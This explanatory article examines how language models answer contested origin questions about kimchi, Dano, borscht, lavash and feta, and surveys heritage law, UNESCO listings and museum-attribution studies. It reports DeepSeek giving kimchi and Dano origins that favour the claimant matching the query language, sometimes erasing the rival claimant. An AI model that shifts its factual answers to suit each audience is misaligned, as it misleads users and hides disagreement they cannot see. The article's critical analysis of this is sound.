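# How language models should answer contested cultural heritage and national origin questions

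## What are contested heritage questions, and why do models' answers matter?

A contested origin question is about where a food, festival, artifact or tradition comes from, or whose it is, when at least two nations or peoples give different answers. People now put these questions to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and at least one government has checked the answers. The subject became public on 9 February 2025, when South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) reported that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek gave kimchi a Korean origin when asked in Korean and a Chinese origin when asked in Chinese.

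Besides kimchi, the salted and fermented vegetables that are a staple in Korea, the agency asked about Dano, a Korean festival on the fifth day of the fifth lunar month. China's Duanwu, known in English as the Dragon Boat Festival, falls on the same day and shares its Chinese characters. The agency also asked about the Northeast Project, a Chinese history programme that Koreans accuse of distorting the region's past. As The Korea Times, in *DeepSeek claims kimchi's origin as 'Korea' in Korean, 'China' in Chinese*, and Asia Economy, in *Kimchi Origin*, reported them, the answers were these:

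| Question | Answer in Korean | Answer in English | Answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does kimchi originate? | A signature Korean food | "Related to Korea" | China, not Korea |
| What festival is Dano? | A traditional Korean festival | A traditional Chinese festival | A traditional Chinese festival |
| Is the Northeast Project legitimate? | Neighbouring countries hold various perspectives | A legitimate initiative in China's interest | A legitimate initiative in China's interest |

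In English, which is neither side's language, DeepSeek's answer on kimchi leaned towards Korea, while its answers to the other two questions matched the Chinese ones. So "each audience hears that the thing is its own" is too simple a description, even on the agency's own evidence. The agency added that ChatGPT and CLOVA X, a model from the Korean company Naver, each gave the same answers whatever the language. Yim reports in *DeepSeek 'excessively' collects personal data* that Reuters corroborated DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

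This is good evidence that the split on kimchi happened, but weak evidence for much beyond that. Three questions in three languages give nine answers. Neither newspaper mentions how often the agency repeated a question or what settings it used. Because a model's output is partly random, one answer per language isn't enough to distinguish a consistent difference from chance. All three questions also concern disputes between Korea and China, and neither newspaper reports how many others the agency tried. By comparison, *Same question, different history* (2026), a study of rival claims to inventions, tested 11 models on 21 disputes in 12 languages, with two forms of each question and five repetitions, for a total of 27,720 answers. Its design included languages in which no claimant had a stake.

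The answer in Chinese may also be the result of translation. A Chinese question about Dano is likely to use the same characters as the Dragon Boat Festival, so "a traditional Chinese festival" may be a correct answer to a slightly different question. Translation is a less likely explanation for the answer in English, unless the agency's English question also used the Chinese festival's name. The newspapers do not give the wording of that question.

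The NIS, which ran the test, had reason to look for faults in DeepSeek. The agency oversees cybersecurity, and *South Korean intel agency warns against DeepSeek privacy risks* (Kim, 2025) reports that its remark about "inconsistent" answers was one item in a warning about data collection. Three days earlier, South Korea had blocked DeepSeek on government devices over how the company gathers user data (Fortune, 2025). The NIS also belongs to one of the two nations in the dispute. The Reuters check makes it unlikely that the kimchi answers were invented or misreported, but it does not show that the three questions were a fair sample.

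### What counts as a contested origin question

A claimant is a nation, people or person that somebody puts forward as the source or rightful holder of something. Borscht, the beetroot soup, has Ukrainian and Russian claimants. Festivals such as Dano can also have rival claimants. Among artifacts, the best-known case is probably the Parthenon sculptures, which Athenian workshops carved in the fifth century BC and which the British Museum now holds. The dispute is over who should have them, since everyone agrees on where they were made. Both Indonesians and Malaysians present batik, the craft of dyeing cloth with patterns drawn in wax, as part of their national culture.

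The questions "where does it come from" and "whose is it" can have different answers, as they do for the sculptures, and the word "origin" has several meanings. A question is contested if people disagree about the answer, even when the evidence strongly favours one claimant.

The query language is the language the user asks in, and a claimant's associated language is the main language of the claimant's nation. DeepSeek's answers about kimchi and Dano favoured the claimant whose associated language matched the query language, both in Korean and in Chinese.

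The Northeast Project falls outside the definition because it concerns the history of a region rather than a dish or a custom, but researchers have studied such disputes more than disputes over food. For example, *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tested four models on the Northeast Project, two island disputes and the wartime "comfort women" issue. These results may not fully carry over to disputes over food and festivals, because a government usually has an official position on an island, which its schools and newspapers repeat, but may have none on a soup.

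### Why nations care who gets the credit

Sociologists call the food version of these disputes gastronationalism. DeSoucey (2010), in *Gastronationalism*, used the word to describe both how people use the making, selling and eating of food to sustain attachment to a nation and how producers use national feeling to make and market food.

DeSoucey built a database of all 790 foods that gained protected status under the European Union's origin labels between 1992 and the end of 2007, and looked for patterns across the 21 countries that held them. Such a label, called a geographical indication, legally reserves a product name for producers in a named place. It is worth money because it keeps competitors elsewhere from selling under the name. She also spent four months in France among producers of foie gras, the fattened liver of a force-fed duck or goose. She visited 10 farms and 7 production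 facilities and interviewed 40 people, including farmers, chefs, activists and local officials. Animal rights organisations abroad oppose foie gras as cruel, but in France it is a symbol of national identity and culinary history. DeSoucey argues that people experience an attack on a nation's food as an assault on its heritage, whatever the attack is about.

The foie gras quarrel is about cruelty, though, and no second nation was claiming the dish, so it helps explain why a nation defends a food more than how two nations fight over one. Xie (2015) studies a closer parallel to the kimchi case: disputes between China and South Korea over the ownership of culture. Xie attributes these disputes to the cultural nationalism flourishing in both countries and regards clashes on the issue as inevitable.

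Governments do take part in these disputes. In 2019 the Russian foreign ministry's Twitter account presented borscht as one of Russia's most famous dishes, which many Ukrainians took as an attempt to appropriate it. Ukraine sought recognition from UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, and in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, UNESCO added Ukrainian borscht cooking to its list of heritage in need of urgent safeguarding. DeSoucey's concept concentrates on the state, as Ichijo observed in a review of later research, but the state does not always lead these efforts. In *Culinary Tensions*, Demgenski studied China's failed attempts to get its cuisine onto UNESCO's main list of intangible cultural heritage, UNESCO's term for living practices such as cooking, festivals and crafts. The attempts came mainly from private businesses, local governments and a trade association, and national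 heritage experts joined late.

A chatbot's statement about kimchi therefore reaches people who already have money or pride at stake, as well as governments that have begun to treat chatbot answers as a security matter. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* accuses DeepSeek of concealing key facts about Estonia's security and inserting Chinese propaganda.

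### How a model comes to give an answer

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can affect what a user reads about kimchi, since the model does not contain a table of dishes and their countries.

In pre-training, the developer has the model predict text across a very large collection of documents, most of them from the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the result a "base model", which has general background knowledge. Whatever the model has learned about kimchi is a by-product of this process. It is a set of tendencies about which words follow which, drawn from recipes, news stories, encyclopedias and forum arguments, and no editor decided what it should contain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current systems still perform worse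 in languages that are rarer in their training data, which puts a claimant at a disadvantage if their case exists mostly in one of those languages.

A base model continues text and is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, which the safety reports mostly call fine-tuning, the developer makes it into one by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings that people or other models give its attempts. The developer's choices affect the model more directly at this stage. Raters may reward an answer that mentions both claimants, picks a side confidently, or keeps to a government's line, and the model will shift towards whatever they reward.

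When the developer then turns the model into a product, it usually begins every conversation with instructions that the user normally doesn't see. These can cover how the model should handle disputed subjects. Many products also search the web when a question arrives and add the pages they find to the model's input. An answer about Dano then depends partly on which pages the search returned, and a search in Chinese tends to return Chinese pages. Finally, the model writes its reply one word or part of a word at a time, choosing among likely continuations with some randomness.

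DeepSeek's Chinese answer on kimchi could have come from any of these stages, and we cannot tell which from the reported answers. Yim notes that when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, the app suggested talking about something else. That looks like deliberate control of one subject, but it does not establish that the company also wrote a rule about kimchi. The agency's findings describe DeepSeek as it was in early 2025, and the product may have changed since. Developers continually update many systems after release, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

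### Why a chatbot is not like an encyclopedia

Reference works drew complaints about kimchi's origin before chatbots did. In 2021 Google's English site gave China as the place of origin while its Korean site gave Korea, according to Kang's *Google Corrects Search Results Distorting 'Kimchi Origin is China'*. VANK, a Korean civic group that campaigns on such matters, protested, and Google deleted or corrected the passages. Shortly afterwards Seo Kyung-duk, a professor at Sungshin Women's University in Seoul, spent three days checking Google and Wikipedia with Korean volunteers in 28 countries. Seo and the volunteers collected and published the errors, which the reporters Han and Kim described.

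So answers that differ by language are not new, and an encyclopedia can be as one-sided as any model. But those campaigns dealt with text that stayed the same until someone edited it. Volunteers in different countries could open the pages, compare them and take screenshots, and when Google changed the text, everyone could see the change.

A chatbot writes each answer for one user, in one language, and nobody else sees it. A Korean user who reads that kimchi is a signature Korean food has no reason to suspect that a user in Shanghai is reading the opposite. Someone who reads both languages can ask again in the other one, but they still can't see what other people were told. The harm is greatest when the answer is an erasure, which presents one claimant as settled fact and names no rival, because the reader then has no sign that there is anything to check. DeepSeek's Chinese answer on kimchi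 mentioned Korea, though only to rule it out, while its Korean answer, as the newspapers quoted it, was an erasure.

Models' answers are also harder to correct. A developer that receives a complaint can retrain the model or change its instructions, but there is no single sentence to fix, and an outsider who gets one better answer learns little about the next thousand. The audience is also very large, with almost a billion people using general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February of that year.

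### The same dispute in a translation tool

The kimchi dispute has also reached translation programs, even though nobody asks them for their view of history. On 28 April 2026 Seo complained that Google Translate turned the Korean word for kimchi into the Chinese *pao cai*, which he called a completely different food. Asia Economy's *Dokdo or Takeshima, Kimchi or Paocai?* reports that he also objected to the program translating Dokdo into Japanese as Takeshima, the Japanese name for a group of islets that South Korea controls and Japan claims. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the case in its public database of AI incidents as involving harm to communities and cultural rights. The text of the entry, *Google Translate Mistranslates Korean Cultural Terms, Causing Controversy*, is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official view.

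Seo had already made the same point about *pao cai* in 2022, the year Google dropped the word "Chinese" from its English translation of "cabbage for kimchi" after protests, as Asia Economy's *Google Removes 'Chinese' from English Translation of 'Cabbage for Kimchi'* recounts. Four years later, the larger complaint about *pao cai* was still unresolved.

Whether *pao cai* is a wrong translation of kimchi depends on what the translation is for. *Pao cai* is a general Chinese word for vegetables fermented in brine, and on its own it usually refers to the pickles of Sichuan. Chinese speakers also commonly use it for kimchi. In 2021, the South Korean government's translation guidelines made *xinqi* the Chinese name for kimchi, but usage has been slow to change, even in South Korea. Asia Economy's *Controversy Over Kimchi Labeled as "Pao Cai" in Seoul's Official Promotional Materials* reports that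 in March 2026 a Seoul city councillor found *pao cai* on the city's own Chinese-language website and in its tourist guidebook. A program that learns from existing translations will tend to use *pao cai* because it is common, not because of any view about Korea.

The choice of word also affects how to interpret the NIS test. Read literally, a question in Chinese about where *pao cai* comes from is about a family of pickles that includes Sichuan's, so "China" is a reasonable answer, whereas *xinqi* refers to the Korean dish. DeepSeek's reply explicitly denied a Korean origin, which suggests that the question was about kimchi, or that the model read it that way, but it is hard to be sure without the Chinese wording.

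## What does "where does it come from" mean, and what can settle it?

"Where does it come from" can mean several things. Someone who asks this about a dish may want to know who first wrote about it, or where cooks developed the version people eat today. A shopkeeper may only want to know who is allowed to print the name on a label. These questions can have different answers for the same dish, and evidence that settles one often doesn't help settle another.

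| What the question may mean | Evidence that bears on it | Can it have a single answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the earliest trace? | Dated texts, food remains, residues in pots | Yes, until someone finds an older one |
| Where does the name come from? | Old spellings, sound changes, loanwords | Usually, but the name and the thing may have different histories |
| What is the ancestor of the whole family of similar things? | Archaeology, comparison of techniques | Often not, because people can find the same method independently |
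| Where did the specific modern form develop? | Dated recipes, the history of the ingredients | Often, once it is clear which features count |
| Who practises it now? | Surveys, fieldwork, sales | Rarely |
| Who has official recognition? | The register of the body that grants it | Yes for each entry, but several countries can have entries |
| Who owns it, or its name, in law? | Statutes, registrations, court rulings | Usually, within one legal system |

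Many arguments about heritage go wrong because someone uses evidence about one of these meanings to settle a question about another. For example, people cite an old text about pickles as proof of who invented a modern dish, or a UNESCO listing as proof of who was first.

### Kimchi and pao cai

Surya and Nugroho (2023), in *Kimchi throughout millennia*, argue that kimchi is Korean and thousands of years old. The oldest text they rely on is the *Classic of Poetry*, a collection of Chinese verse from the eleventh to seventh centuries BC. In one poem, people cut up cucumbers to make a pickle and offer it to their ancestors. Koreans read the character for this pickle as *jeo*. Because this character differs from those for *pao cai*, Surya and Nugroho conclude that kimchi and *pao cai* are distinct foods. They also retell a story from a Chinese book of about 239 BC, in which Confucius hears that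 King Wen of Zhou loved *jeo* made from sweet flag, a marsh plant. Confucius needs three years to get used to the taste. They infer that kimchi was unfamiliar to the Chinese and so did not come from China.

Neither inference is convincing. Languages replace their words, so a difference between the modern Chinese word and one used some three thousand years ago doesn't show that the foods differ. King Wen, who loved the dish, ruled a state in what is now China. These texts concern pickled vegetables in general, so they don't make kimchi Chinese either, though they would favour China if the earliest written trace settled the matter. Early Koreans left few texts, so the lack of an equally old Korean record is weak evidence about what they ate.

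Calling every old pickle "kimchi" leads to odd claims about origin. *From Ancient Fermentations to Modern Biotechnology*, a 2025 review, traces descriptions of vegetable fermentation in China back to the Song dynasty (tenth to thirteenth centuries AD). It then cites a Chinese poetry book, compiled more than a thousand years before the Song, as evidence that kimchi is about 4,000 years old. These two claims are consistent only if the pickles in the Chinese poem were Korean.

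Archaeology doesn't help much here. Surya and Nugroho point to Korean pottery from about 6000 BC, but the pots alone don't show that people fermented vegetables in them, since they could have been used to store or cook other food. There is also little reason to expect that all these pickles have a single origin. The bacteria that sour a pickle already live on the vegetables, and salt holds back many of their competitors, so anyone who packs salted vegetables into a jar for the winter may discover fermentation by accident. People in China, Korea and elsewhere could have done so separately, and they certainly learned from each other later.

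The origin of the name is a separate question. The most common explanation derives "kimchi" from *chimchae*, a Korean word written with two Chinese characters that mean roughly "soaked vegetables". Yang, Jang and colleagues object to such histories in *Origin names of gochu, kimchi, and bibimbap* (2015), and blame scholars who know Chinese characters for distorting the history of Korean food. Even if the common explanation is right, it shows only that educated Koreans wrote with Chinese characters, as they did for most purposes. Similarly, the English word "beef" comes from French, but this doesn't show that the English learned to eat cattle from the French.

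Most people who ask about kimchi probably mean the modern dish of cabbage with garlic, red chilli and usually some fermented seafood. The chilli helps date this version, because chilli plants are native to the Americas and could reach Asia only after Columbus's voyage of 1492. On the usual account, they came to Korea around the time of the Japanese invasions of the 1590s. A Korean encyclopedia of 1614 mentions them, and chilli appears in written kimchi recipes in the eighteenth century.

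Surya and Nugroho disagree, citing the *Samguk Sagi*, a Korean chronicle completed in 1145, as evidence that chilli had grown in Korea for over 2,000 years. They point to an island called Chodo, where they believe farmers grew chilli, and to a threat to tear someone apart like kimchi, which they take to mean that the kimchi was cabbage. The botanical evidence against their claim about chilli is much stronger. The *cho* in the island's name is probably the character for Sichuan pepper, an unrelated Asian spice that people used long before chilli arrived. Surya and Nugroho are also careless with dates. They date a children's dictionary to 1343 but say it came after the Korean alphabet, which they date to the 1440s.

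Yang and colleagues also reject the usual history of chilli. Jang, Chung and colleagues (2015), in *Discussion on the origin of kimchi, representative of Korean unique fermented vegetables*, dispute the related view that kimchi is only 100 years old. The same five people wrote both papers, so the papers shouldn't count as independent support for each other. The two sides may disagree about kimchi's age because they mean different things by "kimchi". Whole-cabbage kimchi in its present form is fairly recent, but Koreans have fermented vegetables for far longer than a century.

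The modern dish's late date does not weaken the Korean claim to it. Kim Hong-Ryul, of Cheongju University, argues that the main difference between kimchi and *pao cai*, Japanese *tsukemono* or sauerkraut is *jeotgal*, a seasoning of salted and fermented seafood. Not every kimchi contains *jeotgal*, so it can't strictly define the dish. But whichever of the usual features one picks, the evidence suggests that cooks combined them in Korea. Just as tomatoes don't make Neapolitan pizza Mexican, the use of chilli from the Americas doesn't change where kimchi was developed.

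About 90% of Koreans made kimchi themselves or helped others make it, according to a 2012 South Korean government survey. Ethnic Koreans in north-eastern China, who are Chinese citizens, make it too, so the practice belongs to a people more than to a state. *Pao cai* is also popular. The market for Sichuan *pao cai* was worth over 40 billion yuan (about 6 billion US dollars) in 2018, according to *ISO 24220:2020*, an article from the American standards body ANSI.

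That article describes a document that caused much of the recent quarrel. In December 2020 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes technical standards for industry, issued *Pao cai (salted fermented vegetables)*. The four-page standard covers categories of *pao cai*, requirements for safety, labelling and transport, and test methods. A Chinese state-run newspaper presented it as a standard for the kimchi industry, and many Koreans were furious. Yet its scope statement ends, "This document does not apply to kimchi." That exclusion was still in the catalogue entry after ISO finished a routine review in March 2026.

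The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, adopted an international standard for kimchi in 2001. The standard specifies what a product must contain to be sold under that name. A committee can write such a standard without settling the food's history, and the standard doesn't give any country ownership. Factories in China make kimchi and export it to South Korea under that name, and no Korean body has a general right to stop them.

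### What a UNESCO listing certifies

UNESCO has recognized kimchi traditions from both Korean states. In December 2013, a UNESCO committee meeting in Baku added "Kimjang: Making and Sharing Kimchi in the Republic of Korea" to the Representative List of the Intangible Cultural Heritage of Humanity (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Kimjang*, 2013). North Korea's "Tradition of kimchi-making in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea" followed in 2015. The South Korean entry covers *kimjang*, the custom of gathering before winter to make and share kimchi, not the recipe. It is narrower than kimchi-making as a whole, which South Korea added to its national heritage list in 2017 (Kwon, *Kimchi-making becomes intangible heritage*, 2017).

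UNESCO's *Basic Texts of the 2003 Convention* (2018) contains the rules for such listings, including the convention on intangible heritage and the official guidance for applying it. Article 2 defines this heritage as the practices, knowledge and skills that communities "recognize as part of their cultural heritage". The test is therefore whether a community sees a practice as part of its own heritage, so communities in two different countries can both pass it for the same soup. The same article describes communities as constantly recreating this heritage, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was invented at a single moment.

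To place a practice on the Representative List, a state has to show that:

- the practice fits the definition in Article 2;
- the listing will help to make such heritage visible and encourage dialogue;
- there are measures to protect and promote the practice;
- the community took part in the nomination as widely as possible and consented to it;
- the practice is already in an inventory of heritage present on the state's territory.

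The convention also provides for a List of Intangible Cultural Heritage in Need of Urgent Safeguarding. To add a practice to this list, a state must show that the practice is at risk and present a plan to keep it alive. A state does not have to show for either list that its people were the first to do something, or that nobody else does it.

An evaluation body of six experts and six non-governmental organisations checks the nomination against the criteria and makes a recommendation, and a committee of 24 states decides. The nomination may well include a history of the practice, but the applicant supplies it, and the evaluators' task does not include judging between rival histories. A listing is therefore good evidence that people in a country practise and value something, but poor evidence of where it began.

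Several other provisions support the same conclusion. UNESCO encourages states that share a practice to nominate it jointly, and a later nomination can extend an existing entry to communities in other countries. Article 3 of the convention leaves rights and obligations under intellectual property treaties unchanged. UNESCO's ethical principles also state that "authenticity and exclusivity should not constitute concerns and obstacles" in safeguarding heritage.

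Governments and the public often treat a listing as a certificate of ownership. Van der Laarse, who studies the political use of folklore in Europe, argues that the convention has helped to stimulate disputes over who owns heritage. *Intellectual property as a blind spot in the UNESCO Convention* (Bortolotto and Ubertazzi, 2023) finds that the convention's governing bodies are inconsistent about intellectual property and neither acknowledge nor address the problem. It adds that the resulting misunderstandings help the system to run, because participants with contradictory views can keep working together. If so, a culture minister can announce that the nation has secured ownership of its dish while UNESCO's staff believe the listing gives it no such thing.

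Joint nominations are UNESCO's preferred remedy. *Let's get together* (Bortolotto, 2026) discusses the best-known example, traditional Korean wrestling, which UNESCO listed jointly for North and South Korea in 2018. The two countries still have separate entries for kimchi.

### Borscht, lavash and the fifth day of the fifth month

A government's account of a UNESCO listing can differ greatly from UNESCO's own, as it did with borscht. When UNESCO put Ukrainian borscht cooking on the urgent list in July 2022, it stated that this "does not imply exclusivity, nor ownership", according to WUNC's *UNESCO declares borsch cooking an endangered Ukrainian heritage* (2022). *Ukrainian borscht is inscribed on the UNESCO list of intangible cultural heritage*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Culture and Information Policy, claims that borscht "should be associated exclusively with Ukraine" because people there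 began cooking it hundreds of years ago and still cook it best. Moscow vehemently opposed the listing. The Times of Israel's *A dish served cold* notes that borscht is also widely eaten in Russia, other formerly Soviet countries and Poland, and is common in Ashkenazi Jewish cooking.

The history of borscht supports Ukraine on one meaning of the question and is less clear on others. The name probably comes from a Slavic word for hogweed, a wild plant once cooked in a sour soup that no modern nation has a special claim to. WUNC mentions possible roots in Kievan Rus, the medieval state around Kyiv to which both Ukrainians and Russians trace their history. The beetroot version came later, and food historians mostly place its development in what is now Ukraine. So "Ukrainian" is a good answer for the modern beetroot soup, but the dish isn't foreign to the other people who have cooked it for generations.

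There is less evidence about the origin of lavash, a thin flatbread. Bakers from Turkey to Iran and beyond made such breads long before anyone kept records of them, and no known evidence shows where they began. In 2014 UNESCO listed lavash as an expression of culture in Armenia. In CESRAN's *UNESCO as an Ethno-Political Entrepreneur*, a commentator objects that millions of people in Turkey, Iran and Azerbaijan eat it every day, and asks how declaring it exclusively Armenian promotes respect for diversity. The commentator is right about who eats lavash, but the listing did not declare it exclusively Armenian. Like the Ukrainian ministry, the commentator reads the listing as a title of ownership, but from the side that would lose out.

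Three years earlier, UNESCO had listed *keşkek*, a stew of wheat and meat, for Turkey, and RFE/RL reported that this angered Armenians who regard the dish as their own *harissa*. A group of ethnographers began collecting information on it. In 2016 Azerbaijan, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Turkey obtained a joint listing for making and sharing flatbread, whose title includes lavash. Lavash is now on the same UNESCO list twice, for different countries, and under UNESCO's rules this isn't a contradiction.

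Dano and the Dragon Boat Festival are a different kind of case, because they share a date but their customs have separate histories. People in China celebrated the day long before the surviving Korean records begin, and the two names share Chinese characters. If the question is about the date or the name, the answer is China. People in China race dragon boats, eat rice dumplings wrapped in leaves and, in many places, commemorate the ancient poet Qu Yuan. The best-known Korean celebration is the Danoje of Gangneung, a city on the east coast. People there honour local mountain deities, hold shamanic rites and perform a masked drama, and none of these customs comes from the story of Qu Yuan.

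UNESCO recognised the Gangneung Danoje as a masterpiece of intangible heritage in 2005, moved it to the Representative List in 2008 and listed China's Dragon Boat Festival in 2009. The Korean entry covers one city's festival and did not prevent the Chinese listing, though many Chinese people had seen the Korean application as an attempt to steal the Dragon Boat Festival. It is accurate to call the Danoje a Korean festival on a date of Chinese origin. DeepSeek's description of Dano as a traditional Chinese festival leaves out everything that people in Gangneung do.

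### Who may call a cheese feta

Unlike UNESCO recognition, a geographical indication gives exclusive rights. Feta cheese is the most instructive example because the parties argued about history in front of judges. The European Commission, the EU's executive, reserved the name for Greek producers in 1996. The European Court of Justice cancelled the registration in 1999, ruling that the Commission had ignored the long use of the name in other member states. The Commission then sent every member state a questionnaire, consulted a scientific committee and registered the name again in 2002. Germany and Denmark sued, with support from France and the United Kingdom, but the court ruled against them in *Feta II* (2005).

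What the judges had to decide was mainly whether "feta" had become generic, meaning the common name for a type of cheese wherever people make it. The evidence was mixed:

- Dairies had produced feta in Denmark since the 1930s, in France since 1931 and in Germany since 1972.
- Until 1988 Greece itself had imported cow's-milk cheese under the name, although the traditional cheese uses milk from sheep and goats.
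- Most Danish consumers thought the name was generic, while most Greek consumers associated it with a place.
- Greeks ate more than 85% of the EU's feta, measured per head.
- Sellers in other countries often put Greek imagery on the label, which suggested that their customers thought of feta as Greek.

In 1985 the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament that feta was a type of cheese and not a designation of origin. The judges gave this little weight because the EU then had no system for protecting such names. On balance, they found that the Commission could lawfully treat the name as not generic.

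Denmark had also argued that feta did not come specifically from Greece, either as a name or as a product, because several Balkan countries had traditionally made and eaten it. The court accepted that people had long made white cheese in brine across the Balkans and the south-eastern Mediterranean, and replied only that those cheeses had other names. According to *Court of Justice Press Release (92/05)*, the court's summary of the ruling, the word "feta" comes from the Italian *fetta*, meaning "slice", and entered Greek in the seventeenth century. So Greek producers could win the exclusive right to a name of Italian origin for a kind of cheese that their neighbours had also long made.

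The legal terms are easy to misunderstand. Feta is a "protected designation of origin", the stricter of the EU's two main kinds of geographical indication. Under these rules, a cheese "originates" in a region if producers make it there and the place gives it its qualities, regardless of who made the first one. A product can also come from a known place and have an unprotected name. Cheddar is named after an English village, but anyone may use the name for cheese of that type.

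The protected area doesn't match the nation either. It covers mainland Greece and the department of Lesbos, so a Greek dairy on Crete can't call its cheese feta. The right to use the name also depends on the legal system. Austria reserved it for Greek products under a 1972 treaty, while American dairies still sell their own feta at home. The trade site yumda reports that Danish producers kept using the name for cheese exported outside the EU, and that Denmark argued the EU rules did not cover such exports. The court rejected that argument in 2022.

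### Countries that did not exist yet

People who ask where something comes from usually expect the name of a country, but many of the things in dispute are older than the countries that claim them. Goguryeo is the hardest case in the dispute between Korea and China. The kingdom lasted, by the traditional dates, from 37 BC to AD 668, and at its height it covered much of the Korean peninsula and of what is now north-eastern China. Its early capitals are in present-day China, but in 427 its rulers moved the capital to Pyongyang, now the capital of North Korea.

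Chinese scholars connected with the Northeast Project described Goguryeo as a regional regime of an ethnic minority within China. Koreans count it among their Three Kingdoms. Surya and Nugroho follow the Korean view without discussion, so their argument treats food in all three kingdoms as Korean. A third-century Chinese chronicle describes the people of Goguryeo as skilled at making fermented foods. Korean writers often cite this as early evidence for kimchi, but anyone who considers Goguryeo part of Chinese history could cite the same line for China.

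The Korean side has the stronger case. The medieval kingdom of Goryeo, from which the name "Korea" comes, took its own name from Goguryeo, and its scholars recorded Goguryeo's history alongside that of the other two kingdoms in the *Samguk Sagi*. For reasons like these, most historians outside China place Goguryeo in Korean history. But that is a judgement about who inherited the kingdom's traditions, and a kingdom can have more than one heir. After the kingdom fell in 668, some of its people ended up in China and others in the Korean kingdom of Silla. Its inhabitants weren't citizens of any modern state and could not have been "Korean" or "Chinese" in the present sense.

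For buildings and sites, which are covered by a separate 1972 convention, UNESCO avoids the problem by having each state nominate what stands on its own territory. In 2004 it listed Goguryeo tombs in North Korea and, as a separate entry, Goguryeo capitals and tombs in China. This works because tombs stay in one place, but a way of preserving vegetables doesn't. For food and customs, it is usually more accurate to name the people or kingdom of the time and then say where its territory lies today. "Cooks in Goguryeo, a kingdom in what are now North Korea and north-eastern China" is clumsier than the name of a country, but it doesn't take a side that the evidence can't support.

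### Invented traditions

States can also be older than the traditions they claim. *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), edited by the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Terence Ranger, collects studies of customs that look ancient but are recent and often deliberately designed. In the introduction, Hobsbawm defines an invented tradition as a set of ritual or symbolic practices that implies a largely artificial continuity with a suitable past. In another chapter, Hugh Trevor-Roper argues that an English industrialist devised the modern short kilt in the eighteenth century and that most clan tartans are later still. Foods can have similar histories. Thailand's government promoted pad thai as a national dish around the time of the Second World War, as part of a campaign to build a modern Thai nation.

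The idea is useful for contested origin questions because it separates the age of a practice from the age of its national meaning. Koreans have fermented vegetables for many centuries, but kimchi became an emblem in government campaigns abroad only recently. Surya and Nugroho write that kimchi was considered an inferior food before the 1980s, and that South Korea made its cuisine a tool of diplomacy in 2010. Van der Laarse describes European populists who similarly use both real and imagined folklore to support claims about who belongs to a territory.

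In *Tradition, Genuine or Spurious* (1984), the anthropologists Richard Handler and Jocelyn Linnekin objected to dividing traditions into genuine and invented ones. Drawing on their research in Quebec and Hawaii, they argued that no tradition is passed down unchanged, because people always select from the past and reinterpret it for present purposes. If they are right, calling a festival invented doesn't distinguish it from any other festival, although it can harm a people whose claim to land or recognition depends on their customs.

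The objection is persuasive about authenticity, and it fits UNESCO's definition of heritage as something that communities constantly recreate. It is less persuasive about dates. Whether anyone put chilli in kimchi in 1100 is a factual question, and how Koreans feel about the dish today doesn't change the answer. A historian can therefore show that a custom began in 1950 without calling it fake, and the people who practise it can accept that date and still call the custom theirs.

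## How often do models get documented origins wrong?

Many things have a well-documented origin that nobody disputes. When a model gets one of these wrong, the likely cause is ignorance rather than slant, which is a systematic tendency to favour one claimant over a rival. For example, a model that places mole poblano, a Mexican sauce, in Peru isn't favouring a rival claimant, since Peru doesn't claim the sauce.

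Auditors can't distinguish bias from ordinary error if they test a model only on disputed items. Suppose a model credits China with 22% of the Korean dishes that some people in China also claim, and with 20% of the Korean dishes that nobody in China claims. Most of the first figure is then confusion between neighbouring cuisines, and only two percentage points need another explanation.

Several recent studies help show how often models get documented origins wrong. Most of them use photographs, which makes the task harder than a typed question because the model must first recognise the food. Someone who types a question about where kimchi comes from has already named it. The error rates in the photograph studies therefore probably overstate how often a model would get a typed question wrong.

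### Museum objects

Jiang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Pothen*, tested whether models can identify a museum object from its image alone. They used 750 ceramics, paintings, sculptures and pieces of metalwork from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty, originally from the Americas, Europe, East Asia and the ancient Mediterranean. For each object, a model had to give the title, culture, period, place of origin and maker in its own words. Another model compared the answers with the curators' records, and it agreed with human markers 89% of the time on a sample that both had marked.

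The nine models were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Pixtral-12B and five versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Most are small or cheap, and none was among the leading models when the study appeared in November 2026. The models got all five fields right for 2.1% to 7.9% of objects. This standard is harsh because one wrong field fails the whole record, and titles depend partly on wording. One model was marked wrong for calling a Roman "Statue of a Muse" a "Standing Female Figure". Without the title, the range is 7% to 17%.

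| Field | Lowest score among the nine models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 44% | 65% |
| Period | 40% | 59% |
| Place of origin | 42% | 55% |
| Maker | 27% | 42% |
| Title | 22% | 37% |

The maker was the hardest field after the title, and the scores in the table overstate how often models identified it, because they count "unknown" as correct when the museum doesn't know either. For the 423 objects with a named maker, GPT-4.1-mini was right 16% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 13%. Models got the place and the date right about half the time, and neither was consistently harder than the other.

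The mistakes tended to follow an object's style. The Union Porcelain Works, an American factory, made a small butter dish in 1885. GPT-4.1-mini labelled it French, Qwen-VL-Max Japanese and Pixtral-12B Chinese. Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly identified the factory as the maker of another piece but still assigned that piece to France or Germany.

All nine models identified the culture less often for objects from the Americas (23% to 51%) than for objects from East Asia (55% to 84%). Bias toward the developer's country is therefore a poor explanation for these errors, since it should have made OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini likely to label American pottery as American. American potters often copied European and Asian styles, and a model that relies on appearance will attribute their work to the country where the style originated. Relying on appearance could also matter for a craft such as batik, but much less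 for the Parthenon sculptures, whose origin nobody disputes.

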